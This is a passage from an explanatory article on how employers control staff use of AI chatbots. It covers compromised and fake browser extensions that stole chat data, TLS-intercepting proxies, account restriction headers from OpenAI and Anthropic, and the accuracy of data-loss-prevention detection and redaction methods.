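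RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*, an alert from an information-sharing group for retailers and hotels, reports that the malicious update reached about 400,000 users. Fewer people probably lost data. SiliconANGLE gives the same figure for everyone who had the affected extensions installed, while Cyberhaven counts only browsers that updated during the attack. The code also took account data only from people logged in to Facebook.

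Cyberhaven published a clean version, 24.10.5, which reached customers automatically, and told them to change their Facebook passwords and check their logs. It also worked with federal law enforcement and hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to investigate. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consultants found over 30 other extensions that the same campaign might have compromised, with more than 2.6 million users in total. An alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions*, lists several with AI-themed names, such as "Bard AI chat". The attacker probably targeted many extensions and may not have cared that Cyberhaven's was a security product.

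### Fake AI assistants

Staff can also install a malicious extension themselves. On 29 December 2025, the security company OX Security reported two such extensions to Google. Both imitated AITOPIA's legitimate extension, which adds a chatbot sidebar to web pages. One had over 600,000 users and carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" badge, which is supposed to show that an extension follows recommended practices. The other had over 300,000 users.

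According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, the two extensions asked for consent to collect anonymous usage data. If the user agreed, they recorded the addresses of visited pages and copied whole ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations as these appeared on the page, then sent the data to the attackers' server every 30 minutes. Uninstalling one extension opened a page offering the other. Both were still available the day after OX Security's report, but the store had removed them by the time SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

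Refusing consent worked only until a later update turned the collection back on. Microsoft reported this in March 2026, and had seen activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations. In some cases, browsers with built-in AI agents had downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

An employer cannot avoid this risk by steering staff to an approved account. If the payroll clerk had pasted the record into the business account, as the policy allows, such an extension could still have copied it from the page.

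### The vendors' reply

Browser and security companies answer that employers can manage extensions centrally. An administrator can limit staff to extensions on an approved list, called an allowlist. Microsoft attributes the spread of the fake assistants partly to permissive company policies, and advises employers to take an inventory of extensions and restrict them. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) announced settings that block whole categories of extensions, or those that outside security companies rate as too risky. Google planned to roll these settings out gradually from Chrome 148.

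An allowlist would have kept out the fake assistants if nobody had approved them. It would not have protected Cyberhaven's customers, who had chosen the extension and trusted its publisher. Google's code review did not protect them either, because the malicious version passed it.

Controlling which extension versions are installed is a better defense against that kind of attack. RH-ISAC advises companies to pin extensions to a version they have checked, so that new versions do not install automatically. The malicious Cyberhaven code was active for about 25 hours, so a customer that delayed each update by two days would have avoided it. But delaying updates also delays fixes, and a company that had already received the malicious version needed the clean one immediately.

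Cyberhaven blamed part of the problem on the Chrome Web Store, which it said had few security controls and did not let the company sign its own extension. It planned to host the extension on its own servers and have its software on the laptop verify that nobody had altered it. It also planned to let customers control when updates arrive and to put its security team in charge of the company's access to the store. These measures would make a repeat harder, but customers would depend more on Cyberhaven's servers.

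An employer can avoid a separate DLP extension by using the inspection built into Edge or Chrome. This removes one supplier that an attacker could compromise, but other extensions in the same browser may still be able to read the page. Google acknowledges that many organisations struggle to spot risky behaviour by compromised extensions, and its release notes describe a planned feature that reports when an extension reads data from a page or inserts code into it. These reports might expose a fake AI assistant, but a hijacked DLP extension would be harder to notice because DLP extensions normally read pages.

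## Company proxies, decrypted traffic and account restrictions

Rules inside a browser don't apply when the payroll clerk opens a chatbot's desktop app or uses an AI add-in in a spreadsheet. An employer can cover those too by applying its rules to network traffic, which all of these programs produce. The simplest way is to block sites by name. Finer rules need a proxy that decrypts the traffic, and the AI provider can also help enforce a rule about which account the clerk may use.

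### Blocking by domain name

When a laptop requests a site, a firewall or proxy can check the site's domain name against a list and refuse the connection. Vendors sort sites into categories and keep the lists up to date, so the employer doesn't have to name every site. The French data protection authority's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (CNIL, 2026) gives the example of a company that lets only its purchasing staff reach online shops. Microsoft's network security service, Entra Internet Access, offers this filtering and lets administrators set different rules for different users.

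An employer that has no use for a particular chatbot can block its domain without decrypting traffic or getting the AI provider's cooperation. But the payroll clerk's two accounts share a domain, so blocking it would also cut staff off from the account the employer pays for.

Without decryption, a blocked employee may also not find out why the page failed to load. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on TLS inspection lists a readable error message among the things decryption makes possible.

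### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

Before a browser sends data to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. The laptop keeps a list of trusted authorities, and the browser warns the user if none of them vouches for the certificate.

To intercept traffic, the employer adds an authority of its own to the list by installing that authority's root certificate on the laptop. As Bursztein, in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, explains, any authority on the list can issue a valid certificate for any website. The interception then goes as follows:

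1. The clerk opens the chatbot's page, and the request reaches the proxy.
2. The proxy creates a substitute certificate in the chatbot's name, signs it with the employer's authority and presents it to the browser. The browser finds that authority on the laptop's list and gives no warning.
3. The browser encrypts the clerk's prompt with keys it has agreed with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the prompt and can read, log, change or block it.
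4. If the prompt passes, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, checks the provider's real certificate and forwards the prompt. The answer returns the same way.

Microsoft describes the same arrangement in Entra, with one connection from the browser to Microsoft's service and another from that service to the destination. Administrators have to install the root certificate on every device. A visitor's phone or an employee's own tablet doesn't have it, so its browser would show a warning if the proxy tried to intercept the connection.

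Whoever controls the root certificate's private key can impersonate any website to every laptop that trusts the certificate. Employers have normally had to create and guard this key themselves. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) documented a preview feature in which it generates and operates a separate root authority for each customer. This spares the employer a difficult job, but the employer's laptops then accept certificates from Microsoft's authority. A customer of the inspection service already lets Microsoft decrypt its traffic, so this may require little extra trust.

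The proxy needs the site's name to make the substitute certificate, so Encrypted Client Hello, the TLS extension that hides the name, interferes with interception as well as domain blocking. Microsoft says this is why Entra doesn't support the extension, and an employer that intercepts traffic has good reason to turn it off on its laptops. Valenta (2019) noted in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, a set of security conference slides, that Kazakhstan also read sites' names to choose which ones to intercept, and that encrypting the names would make this harder.

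### Why apps need separate treatment

Some apps accept only a preset list of server certificates. This is called certificate pinning, and it stops TLS interception even on a laptop that trusts the employer's root certificate.

The ChatGPT desktop and phone apps use pinning, according to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The app first checks the certificate against the device's list of trusted authorities, and the proxy's substitute certificate would pass this check. The app then compares the certificate with its own list, and the substitute fails. OpenAI includes the second check to protect users from attackers who have obtained a valid certificate, but it also stops an employer's proxy from decrypting the traffic.

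Browsers have been more permissive about interception. Websites could once have browsers pin their keys, but Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) note in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the check for certificates from an authority that an administrator had installed. Internet Explorer and Edge did not support pinning at the time. The researchers interpreted the exception in Chrome and Firefox as tacit approval of interception. Because of this exception, a chatbot can work normally in a browser behind the company proxy while its app fails on the same laptop.

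OpenAI lets an employer add its own certificates to the app's list and distribute them through device-management software, so that the proxy can read the app's traffic. The employer can also block the apps, because the Android, iOS and desktop apps each use a domain separate from the website's. Staff then can't use the business account in the apps, but they can still use it on the website, where the proxy can inspect what they type. If the employer instead exempts the app from decryption, the app works, but the proxy can't apply any rule about its content.

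An employer can't install the root certificate or the pinning exception on an employee's private phone unless the employee agrees to enrol the phone. The employer can still block the app's domain on the office Wi-Fi, but not on the phone's mobile connection.

### What network inspection covers beyond the browser

A proxy that decrypts traffic can pass the text to the same kind of DLP software that browsers use. Microsoft's version, Purview network data security, also covers installed apps and add-ins. Microsoft says it can inspect text being sent or received and files being uploaded or downloaded. Its catalogue lists more than 34,000 apps, compared with the 21 AI apps for which Edge inspects prompts.

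That breadth depends on the product that handles the traffic. Purview classifies the content, but a separate network service has to intercept it, and Microsoft warns that the supported activities vary by service. In the first version, the network service sent its findings to Purview asynchronously, so a request could take up to half an hour to appear in the log, where an employer could see what had already leaked. Microsoft (2025) then announced that, from mid-November 2025, Purview could act on traffic as it passed through the services of two other vendors, iboss and Netskope.

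As late as June 2026, Microsoft stated that its own network service, Entra, "supports file activities only", although in the same instructions it told administrators to block text as well.

Microsoft has since begun to remove this limit. Its *Create content policies for network content filtering* (2026), revised on 30 June, describes a preview in which Entra sends selected text as well as files to Purview and blocks what the rules forbid. In the worked example, Entra blocks an email containing a Social Security number from being sent through Gmail. *Extend Purview data security to the network layer via Entra GSA integration* (2026), also from Microsoft, scheduled the preview for July and general release for late September to late October. With this version, the employer could block the clerk's paste in any browser whose traffic Entra decrypts.

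Entra can't inspect QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, so Microsoft suggests blocking it with a firewall rule. Most sites then fall back to a connection that Entra can read. Entra also recognises ZIP archives but doesn't open them. When the preview still covered only files, Microsoft said it didn't support apps such as Copilot that use WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. An employer would have to test whether this limit still applies to the chatbots its staff use.

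Administrators may also have to work out which addresses an app uses. Microsoft's example rule for ChatGPT blocks PDF uploads by naming the addresses that receive them, and Microsoft recommends finding such addresses with a browser's developer tools. The rule would probably stop working if OpenAI changed those addresses. Administrators can choose a whole category of sites instead, which needs less upkeep but affects more than one service.

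### The security cost of interception

Interception replaces one encrypted connection with two, and the second is only as secure as the proxy's software. Durumeric and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how much this can weaken security, using data from 2015 and 2016.

The researchers detected interception from the website's end. A browser opens an encrypted connection with a message listing the encryption methods and options it supports, and each browser family has a characteristic list. The browser also sends its name and version in a line called the User-Agent. A proxy usually passes on the User-Agent but makes its own connection to the site, with its own list. If the User-Agent names Chrome but Chrome could not have produced the list, another program probably made the connection. For example, 82% of the intercepted connections offered an option called Heartbeat, which none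 of the four major browsers had ever supported.

The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of popular shopping sites, and Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites. They couldn't see the User-Agent at the Firefox servers, but only certain versions of Firefox contact those servers, so they looked for lists that none of these versions would send.

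| | Period | Connections intercepted | Of those, made less secure | Of those, severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefox update servers** | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| **Shopping sites** | August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| **Cloudflare, US only** | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the user's browser would have achieved alone. "Severely broken" means that an attacker between the proxy and the website could have decrypted the traffic. The paper's introduction gives higher shares for connections made less secure (97%, 32% and 54%) than its results section does. The lower figures are the ones to use because they match the totals from the grade-by-grade breakdown.

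Employers were responsible for a minority of this interception. On the shopping sites, antivirus programs accounted for 58% of the intercepted connections that the researchers could trace to a product, and corporate proxies for 35%. At the Firefox servers, nearly half of the interception came from software on Android phones, mostly on mobile networks.

But corporate equipment did worse than the rest. When connections to the shopping sites passed through a network device, 62.3% were less secure than they would have been without it, and 58.1% were severely broken. The researchers also tested twelve such devices in early 2016. With default settings, eleven weakened the connection and five introduced severe flaws. One of the five, Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway, did not check websites' certificates at all.

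A proxy that skips such a check is dangerous because the browser sees only the substitute certificate and can't examine the real one. If the proxy accepted a server posing as OpenAI, that server could collect the payroll record even if the clerk had pasted it into the approved business account.

Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, tested thirteen such appliances over more than a year and found several security issues. They stress that a flawed company proxy may endanger thousands of people, whereas a flawed antivirus program endangers one computer.

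These percentages describe old equipment and shouldn't be applied to today's products. Several of the weak encryption methods that lowered the grades were already being phased out. Bursztein, a co-author of the 2017 study, also blamed the lack of browser-style automatic updates. That criticism applies less to cloud proxies, which the vendor can update for every customer at once. Users still depend on the proxy's certificate checks.

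Fisher and Valenta, in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, released a public tool that detects interception by the same kind of mismatch. Interception appears to have still been common in August 2019, when PortSwigger's *Researchers aiming to make MITMEngine more accurate and flexible* reported that Cloudflare suspected it in about 16% of the traffic it observed. This doesn't establish an increase from 10.9%, because the earlier study started from a raw rate of 31% at Cloudflare and then excluded networks outside the United States and traffic that looked like bots, which often give a false browser name.

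### Official guidance

CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a US government alert, says that organisations that have decided they need interception should make sure their product validates certificates correctly. Durumeric and colleagues give similar advice and recommend testing the proxy with public websites built for such tests. *Factsheet TLS interception*, from the Dutch government's NCSC, recommended considering the added risks carefully, but the agency no longer maintains the factsheet.

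Newer US guidance from NIST, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), helps organisations monitor traffic to servers in their own data centres. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, made this harder by dropping methods that suited passive monitoring. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) recounts how some companies lobbied for easier inspection while the standard was being written, and how the banking industry later promoted a rival protocol that allowed it. Techniques that rely on controlling the server don't help an employer read what staff send to ChatGPT, because the employer doesn't hold the keys to OpenAI's servers.

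CNIL's non-binding recommendation, adopted in January 2026, covers proxies that staff use to reach the web. It advises employers not to decrypt traffic to sites that pose no particular risk, such as those of banks, health services and public authorities. The proxy should keep decrypted content only if it finds malicious code. Employers that send data to the proxy's vendor to have sites categorised should send domain names rather than full addresses, which can contain personal data.

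An employer could apply most of CNIL's recommendation to a proxy that checks for AI use. For example, Entra's logs record whether the service intercepted each connection or let it bypass inspection, so an administrator can verify that the exemptions work. But CNIL explicitly excludes DLP and the analysis of outgoing traffic from the recommendation. It advises against keeping decrypted content, but it wrote that advice with malware in mind, and a DLP system that stores the clerk's prompt as evidence does nearly the opposite.

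### Account restriction headers

Decryption also lets the company's proxy add an account restriction header to web requests, which separates the clerk's two accounts without judging the content of any prompt. The header lists the permitted organisations, and the provider refuses access if the list doesn't cover the account the person has signed in to.

So the employer states the rule and the provider enforces it. The provider can do this without knowing anything about payroll records, and the proxy doesn't have to identify the clerk's account. But the proxy has to decrypt the request, because it can't add a line to encrypted traffic.

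OpenAI and Anthropic both support such a header. The details come from OpenAI's instructions and from Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Enterprise customers, and organisations on Console, the platform for developers |
| **What the provider checks** | The workspace | The organisation |
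| **Access covered** | The ChatGPT website, and apps on managed devices with a pinning exception | The website, desktop and other apps, API keys, and apps that sign in on a user's behalf |
| **What the user sees** | Forbidden workspaces disappear, with an error only if none is left | An error that mentions network policy and refers the user to the IT administrator |
| **Use without an account** | The employer must block it separately | The instructions don't mention it |

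Anthropic's version covers more traffic than OpenAI's. OpenAI tells administrators to add the header only to requests for the ChatGPT website, so it doesn't restrict a programmer who calls OpenAI's models through the API with a personal key. Anthropic's instructions include its API's address, so a personal key from an unlisted organisation would fail on the company network. Anthropic has a separate version for government agencies, whose contractors may hold accounts with several agencies. That version also covers the programming tool Claude Code and add-ins for Microsoft 365, and it refuses forbidden accounts at the sign-in screen.

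The companies also differ in how much they tell the user. If a ChatGPT user belongs to both a permitted and a forbidden workspace, the forbidden one disappears without explanation. This prevents a mistake without interrupting work, but the employee may not learn that a rule exists and may wonder where their old chats went. Anthropic at least tells the user whom to ask, in an error message. In the government version, the message doesn't list the allowed accounts, so Anthropic advises administrators to keep that list where the help desk can find it.

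Both providers reject requests with a badly formed header, so administrators soon notice the error. A missing header is harder to notice. According to Anthropic's government instructions, a request without the header is not restricted, so if the proxy stopped adding it, everything would appear to work and personal accounts would be accessible again. Anthropic suggests testing the setup by temporarily listing a different organisation and checking that the service refuses one's own account. The proxy must also replace any copy of the header already in the request, since adding a second could defeat the restriction.

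A managed browser can add the line instead of a network proxy. Anthropic's list of compatible products includes one such browser, Island, and its extension. A browser handles the request before encrypting it, so an employer using this method could presumably avoid interception and its security risk, but the restriction would apply only in that browser.

### The payroll clerk behind the proxy

Suppose the clerk's employer has a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace and uses a proxy to intercept traffic on its laptops. When the clerk opens ChatGPT in a browser, the proxy decrypts the request, adds OpenAI's header with the identifier of the employer's workspace, re-encrypts the request and sends it to OpenAI.

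The result depends on how the clerk has signed in. If one login gives access to both the business workspace and a personal one, OpenAI hides the personal workspace, so the clerk pastes the record into the business workspace, as the policy allows. If the personal account has a separate login with no access to the business workspace, OpenAI returns an error and the clerk can't paste anything until they switch accounts.

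Unlike Chrome's DLP rules, the header distinguishes between the clerk's personal and business ChatGPT accounts. But it blocks more than the employer's policy, which only forbids entering personnel records into personal accounts. For example, the header would stop the clerk from using a personal account to plan a holiday during lunch. It doesn't restrict what the clerk types into the business account, so an employer with rules about that would still need DLP.

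The clerk might also use ChatGPT without signing in. OpenAI would then have no account to check, and the record would go through. OpenAI therefore tells administrators to block the part of its site that serves signed-out users. A proxy that decrypts traffic can do this without blocking all of ChatGPT.

In the desktop app, the header would apply only if the employer had distributed the pinning exception. A request from a private phone on a mobile connection would never reach the proxy, so OpenAI would treat the clerk as an ordinary consumer. Anthropic makes the same point about devices off the network, and advises agencies to combine the header with controls that force managed devices to send their traffic through the proxy.

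The employer also needs a separate arrangement with each provider. If the clerk moved from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's header would have no effect, and an employer with no Anthropic contract would have no organisation of its own to put on Anthropic's list. The employer would probably block Claude's domain instead, and would lose nothing by doing so if staff have no approved account there. If a provider offers no such header or ignores it, the employer must either block the service entirely or allow personal accounts along with business ones.

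## How software decides that a prompt breaks the rules

An employer needs software that can recognise a payroll record to stop the clerk from sending it without blocking the clerk's whole personal account. Browser extensions, managed browsers and proxies use much the same detection methods, so they make similar mistakes.

### Number patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors search the prompt for text that fits a set format and return a list of matches, each with a confidence level. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a checksum designed to catch typing errors. The match has high confidence if a word such as "Visa" or an expiry date appears within 300 characters of the digits, and low confidence otherwise.

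The clerk's record also includes a US bank routing number, which has its own checksum. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) gives the formula. The software multiplies the nine digits, in order, by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1, adds the results, and checks that the total is divisible by ten. The number 123456780 gives 150 and passes, while 123456789 gives 159 and fails. About 90% of random nine-digit numbers fail, so the checksum removes most accidental matches.

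Social Security numbers have no checksum. Cisco warns that a rule for them may match other nine-digit numbers, such as a company's internal account IDs. Checking the surrounding text can help avoid these false matches. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a nine-digit number counts only if an account number, a name or a date of birth appears within 250 characters. The clerk's record would meet that condition.

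Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but increases misses. Microsoft says lower confidence levels miss few or no items, but this can only be true of data with a recognisable format. In Jathanna's tests, patterns alone found only 49% of the personal details, because names, places and organisations have no fixed format. *SafeGPT* (2026), which presents a competing tool, also attributes many false alarms to patterns. It says conventional DLP products handle free-text prompts poorly because they don't account for the organisational context.

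### Matching known records and documents

An employer that knows which data it wants to protect can give the software a copy to compare prompts against. In exact data match, the administrator uploads a table of values, such as an extract from the personnel system, and the software stores them as hashes (codes computed from the text). It then flags only values that appear in the table, according to Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching*. This would distinguish an employee's Social Security number from an internal account number, but it would miss the record of someone hired since the last upload, so the table needs regular updates.

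Document fingerprinting recognises filled-in copies of a form. The administrator uploads a blank template, and the software computes a hash that represents its wording. The administrator can require an exact match or set a threshold for partial matches, between 30% and 90% of the text. Microsoft says its version misses password-protected files, files that contain only images, files over 4 MB, and documents that lack some of the original form's text. Fingerprinting would therefore probably fail if the clerk copied only a few fields from a form.

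Saving a document as a PDF or adding a header can change its text enough to prevent an exact match, so Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* suggests partial matching with a high threshold for most purposes. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated documents with similar standard wording.

### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file. Microsoft stores it as readable text in the file's metadata, where other companies' software can also find it. The detector reads the label and looks up what the policy allows, without examining the content, so its accuracy depends on files being labelled correctly. For example, it lets through a payroll file that nobody labelled and stops a harmless memo that someone cautiously marked "Confidential".

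Labels can also get lost when people copy text. In February 2025 an administrator, Ingo-Hampe (2025), reported in *How to apply automatically a sensitivity label from clipboard?* that staff had used Copilot to summarise a confidential document and pasted the summary into an email, and that the email kept its "General" label. This is only one administrator's experience, but it fits how labels work, since a label is metadata attached to the file, not to the text in it. The clerk's pasted record could lose its label in the same way.

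The software must also be able to find the label. Copilot used to look it up through the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage, so rules based on labels didn't apply to files kept on the laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced a change that extends the rules to local files.

### Trained classifiers

An employer can train a classifier to recognise sensitive material that has neither a fixed format nor a known original. In the process described in Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, an administrator supplies one set of documents that belong to a category, such as legal contracts, and another set that don't. The classifier then predicts whether new documents belong, and the administrator corrects its mistakes. A related technique, named entity recognition, labels words in a text as people, places or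 organisations.

Classifiers often do worse on text unlike their training examples. *Bias Ahead* (2026) tested one that looks for prompts likely to produce biased answers, which the paper calls "sensitive" in a different sense from the one used here. When trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, it found only 51% of the sensitive prompts. When the collections were swapped, it found 98.5%, but only because it flagged almost every prompt, and just 22% of the flagged prompts were sensitive.

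The amount of training data matters too. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to find personal details in a sample of 175,000 German emails. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of real items the software finds and the share of its matches that are correct. Scores were lower on a small set of clinical texts, which the researchers attribute to the data, not the design of the models.

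An employer can reduce false alarms by training the classifier on its own documents, which teaches it the company's jargon. If false alarms are still common, Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* advises starting again with a larger and more precise sample. It also suggests combining methods, such as a classifier that recognises contracts and a pattern that finds sums over $100,000.

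### Language models as judges

An employer can also give a language model the prompt and a rule written in ordinary words, and ask whether the prompt breaks the rule. The model returns a verdict and, if asked, a reason. It can consider context that pattern matching misses, such as whether a salary belongs to a named employee or comes from a published pay scale.

Small models that can run on a laptop still miss a lot of sensitive information. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the sensitive statements in users' prompts three models could extract. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, found 52%. After training on examples from a larger model, it found 73%, close to the larger model's 77%. A larger model in the cloud may be more accurate, but using one would usually mean sending the prompt to another company,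 as Chrome's cloud scan does.

Cost is another reason to use a small model first. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) studied a related task, spotting malicious instructions in legal contracts. It found that a cheaper model flagged too much, and that having a stronger model recheck what it flagged fixed this.

Companies often combine several methods. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway that PayPal's developers and applications use to reach AI models. For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway applies pattern rules and a trained model that uses the surrounding words, because the same date can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. If the check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request. The PayPal engineers say the system reduces exposure but doesn't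 guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

### Why most alarms can be false

Recall is the share of sensitive prompts that the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. An employer deciding what to do about an alarm also needs to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common sensitive prompts are. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of sensitive prompts:

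precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In this example with invented figures, staff send 10,000 prompts, of which 2% are sensitive. The software flags 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Sensitive prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 |
| **Flagged** | 180 | 294 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,506 |

Only 180 of the software's 474 alarms are correct, a precision of about 38%. Both of its error rates are low, but harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless prompts produces more false alarms than correct ones.

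Improving recall would barely raise precision, which would be only 40% even if the software caught all 200 sensitive prompts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.3% would raise precision to 86%. A second check on the 474 flagged prompts can have a similar effect. If it kept 95% of the correct alarms and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 171 correct and 29 false alarms would remain, and the software would miss nine more sensitive prompts.

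If the employer in the example blocked every flagged prompt, it would interrupt legitimate work 294 times to stop 180 disclosures. That may be reasonable if each disclosure could expose thousands of customers, but it's hard to justify for a mildly confidential memo. A mistaken warning is less disruptive than a mistaken block, because the user can dismiss it and carry on. But users can also dismiss correct warnings, and they may stop reading warnings if most are mistaken. Microsoft lists lost trust and tired security teams among the effects of false positives. Someone may also have to read the flagged prompts, which reduces staff privacy.

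Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* describes a compromise in which the software blocks a prompt only when confidence is high and warns the user when it is lower. Administrators can also require several matches before a rule applies. This would suit an employer worried about someone uploading the whole staff list, but it might let the clerk's single record through.

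### Removing or replacing the sensitive text

Instead of blocking a prompt, software can mask or remove its sensitive parts, as Prisma Browser does. PayPal's gateway can also replace them with realistic substitutes of the same format, so the provider sees a made-up name instead of the real one. It keeps the original values and restores them in the answer before the user sees it.

Masking can remove information the model needs. Sasidharan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to apply an age-based rule but sees only a masked date. Substitutes keep the sentence intact, but they can produce a wrong answer that looks right. If the software replaced the payroll clerk's salary figure with an invented one, the model would calculate overtime from the invented salary. Putting the real salary back into the answer would not correct the overtime total. For this task, the software should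 hide the name, Social Security number and bank details, but leave the pay and hours unchanged.

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight techniques for keeping sensitive text from a cloud provider. Four are practical today: answering on a local model, replacing sensitive items with placeholders, having a local model rephrase the prompt, and randomly swapping words for similar ones. The other four rely on protected hardware in the cloud, a model split between the laptop and a server, or one of two kinds of cryptography. The researchers only simulated much of the second group, so their results are weak evidence of how well those techniques would work in an office.

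The test used 1,300 invented prompts, in which the researchers had marked 4,014 sensitive items. The table shows the share of items that leaked. An item counted as leaked if all of it, or a fragment of at least four characters, remained in the text sent out.

| | Personal details | Passwords and keys | People or organisations identified by description | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Placeholders, using patterns only** | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
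| **Placeholders, using patterns and name recognition** | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| **The same, plus rephrasing** | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| **The same, but answering locally where possible** | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from not sending the prompt. The local model handled 94% of the prompts containing personal details, partly because these followed simple templates, but only 38% of those containing code. The study didn't measure the quality of the local model's answers.

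The software missed some kinds of item much more often than others. With name recognition switched on, it caught every email address, phone number and Social Security number in the personal prompts, but let through 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names in full. It also let through 80% of employee ID numbers until the researchers added a pattern for that format, after which none got through. An employer could add such a pattern for its own payroll numbers in minutes.

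Pattern matching doesn't help when a prompt identifies someone by description, such as a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. On 20 prompts of this kind, a language model classified the subject as still identifiable in 19 cases after redaction and in all 20 after rephrasing. The identifying relationship is often what the prompt is about, which convincingly explains the result, though the sample is tiny.

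Placeholders also made the answers worse. On 50 prompts with personal details, a model acting as judge preferred the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time. Agyemang and colleagues call this loss in quality modest, but the preference rate doesn't show how much worse the answers were. The models that wrote and judged the answers were small, and stronger ones might handle placeholders better.

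The study's advice to practitioners does not fully match its results. It recommends the full combination to organisations that will accept up to 5% of items leaking word for word, but in its tests the combination leaked 12.3% of the items in code word for word. The leak rates it gives in the advice for placeholders alone also differ from those in its results.

### Realistic substitutes

Jathanna's *SurrogateShield* runs on the user's device and replaces 22 types of personal data with invented values of the same kind. It detects the data first with patterns and checksums, then with named entity recognition, and finally with a small language model that checks the uncertain cases. It also warns about combinations of harmless-looking details. Research that Jathanna cites found that a US postcode, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of the US population.

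On 1,124 test queries, the system had an F1 score of 98.87%. On the 11 types of data that Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio can also detect, it scored 98.7% against Presidio's 89.1%. Name recognition made the biggest difference, raising F1 from 65% to 97% when added to the patterns in a breakdown of 1,060 queries. The final language model added less than one point.

Jathanna compared substitutes with placeholders by measuring how closely each altered query resembled the original in meaning. Substitutes scored 94.85% and Presidio's placeholders scored 81.59%. This result was likely from the start, because a query about an invented "Ashley Wise" resembles one about a real "Sarah Mitchell" more than a query about "[PERSON]" does. It doesn't show that the answers were better, a question Jathanna leaves to a future user study.

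Jathanna also asked another model, Claude Haiku, to guess the original values. It recovered none of the 196 values from the queries with substitutes and three from those with placeholders, a difference too small to prove much.

The detection scores probably overstate the system's accuracy. Claude Sonnet generated the queries to a specification, and Jathanna tuned the confidence thresholds on the same queries used for the test. The 1,060 queries in the breakdown contain 2,282 personal details, more than two each on average, so precision would be lower in an office where only 2% of prompts are sensitive. The breakdown also shows 77 missed details, yet the paper reports that no query leaked any. The software may have caught some of the 77 in a slightly different form, which the strict scoring would count as a miss.

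Restoring the originals can also go wrong. If the software replaced every "Ashley" in an answer, it would corrupt an unrelated mention of Ashley County. Jathanna's system avoids this by looking for parts of a name only if the full name doesn't appear, but if the model rephrases the invented name, it could still remain in the answer.

### When to remove, replace or keep

The September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested how much removing or replacing a sensitive statement in a prompt reduces the usefulness of the answer. The researchers took 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, changed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the original and edited prompts. Another model scored the answers. The scores have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

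In prompts that asked the model to carry out a specific task, removing details about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points. Removing health details raised it by 0.19, which suggests they were irrelevant. Replacing the health details with invented ones lowered the score by 14.04 points compared with removing them, because the model treated the invented details as facts. In personal conversations, replacing health details worked slightly better than removing them, since the model could still respond with sympathy.

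These results suggest that a fixed rule such as "always mask health data" will often be wrong. The researchers therefore trained a small local model to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each statement, based on what the user wants. In its stricter mode, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the provider. In the mode that favours usefulness, the answers were at least as good as the originals 86.8% of the time. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced the training examples, helped label the test data and judged the results, so its judgments may be biased towards the small model, which was trained on its examples.

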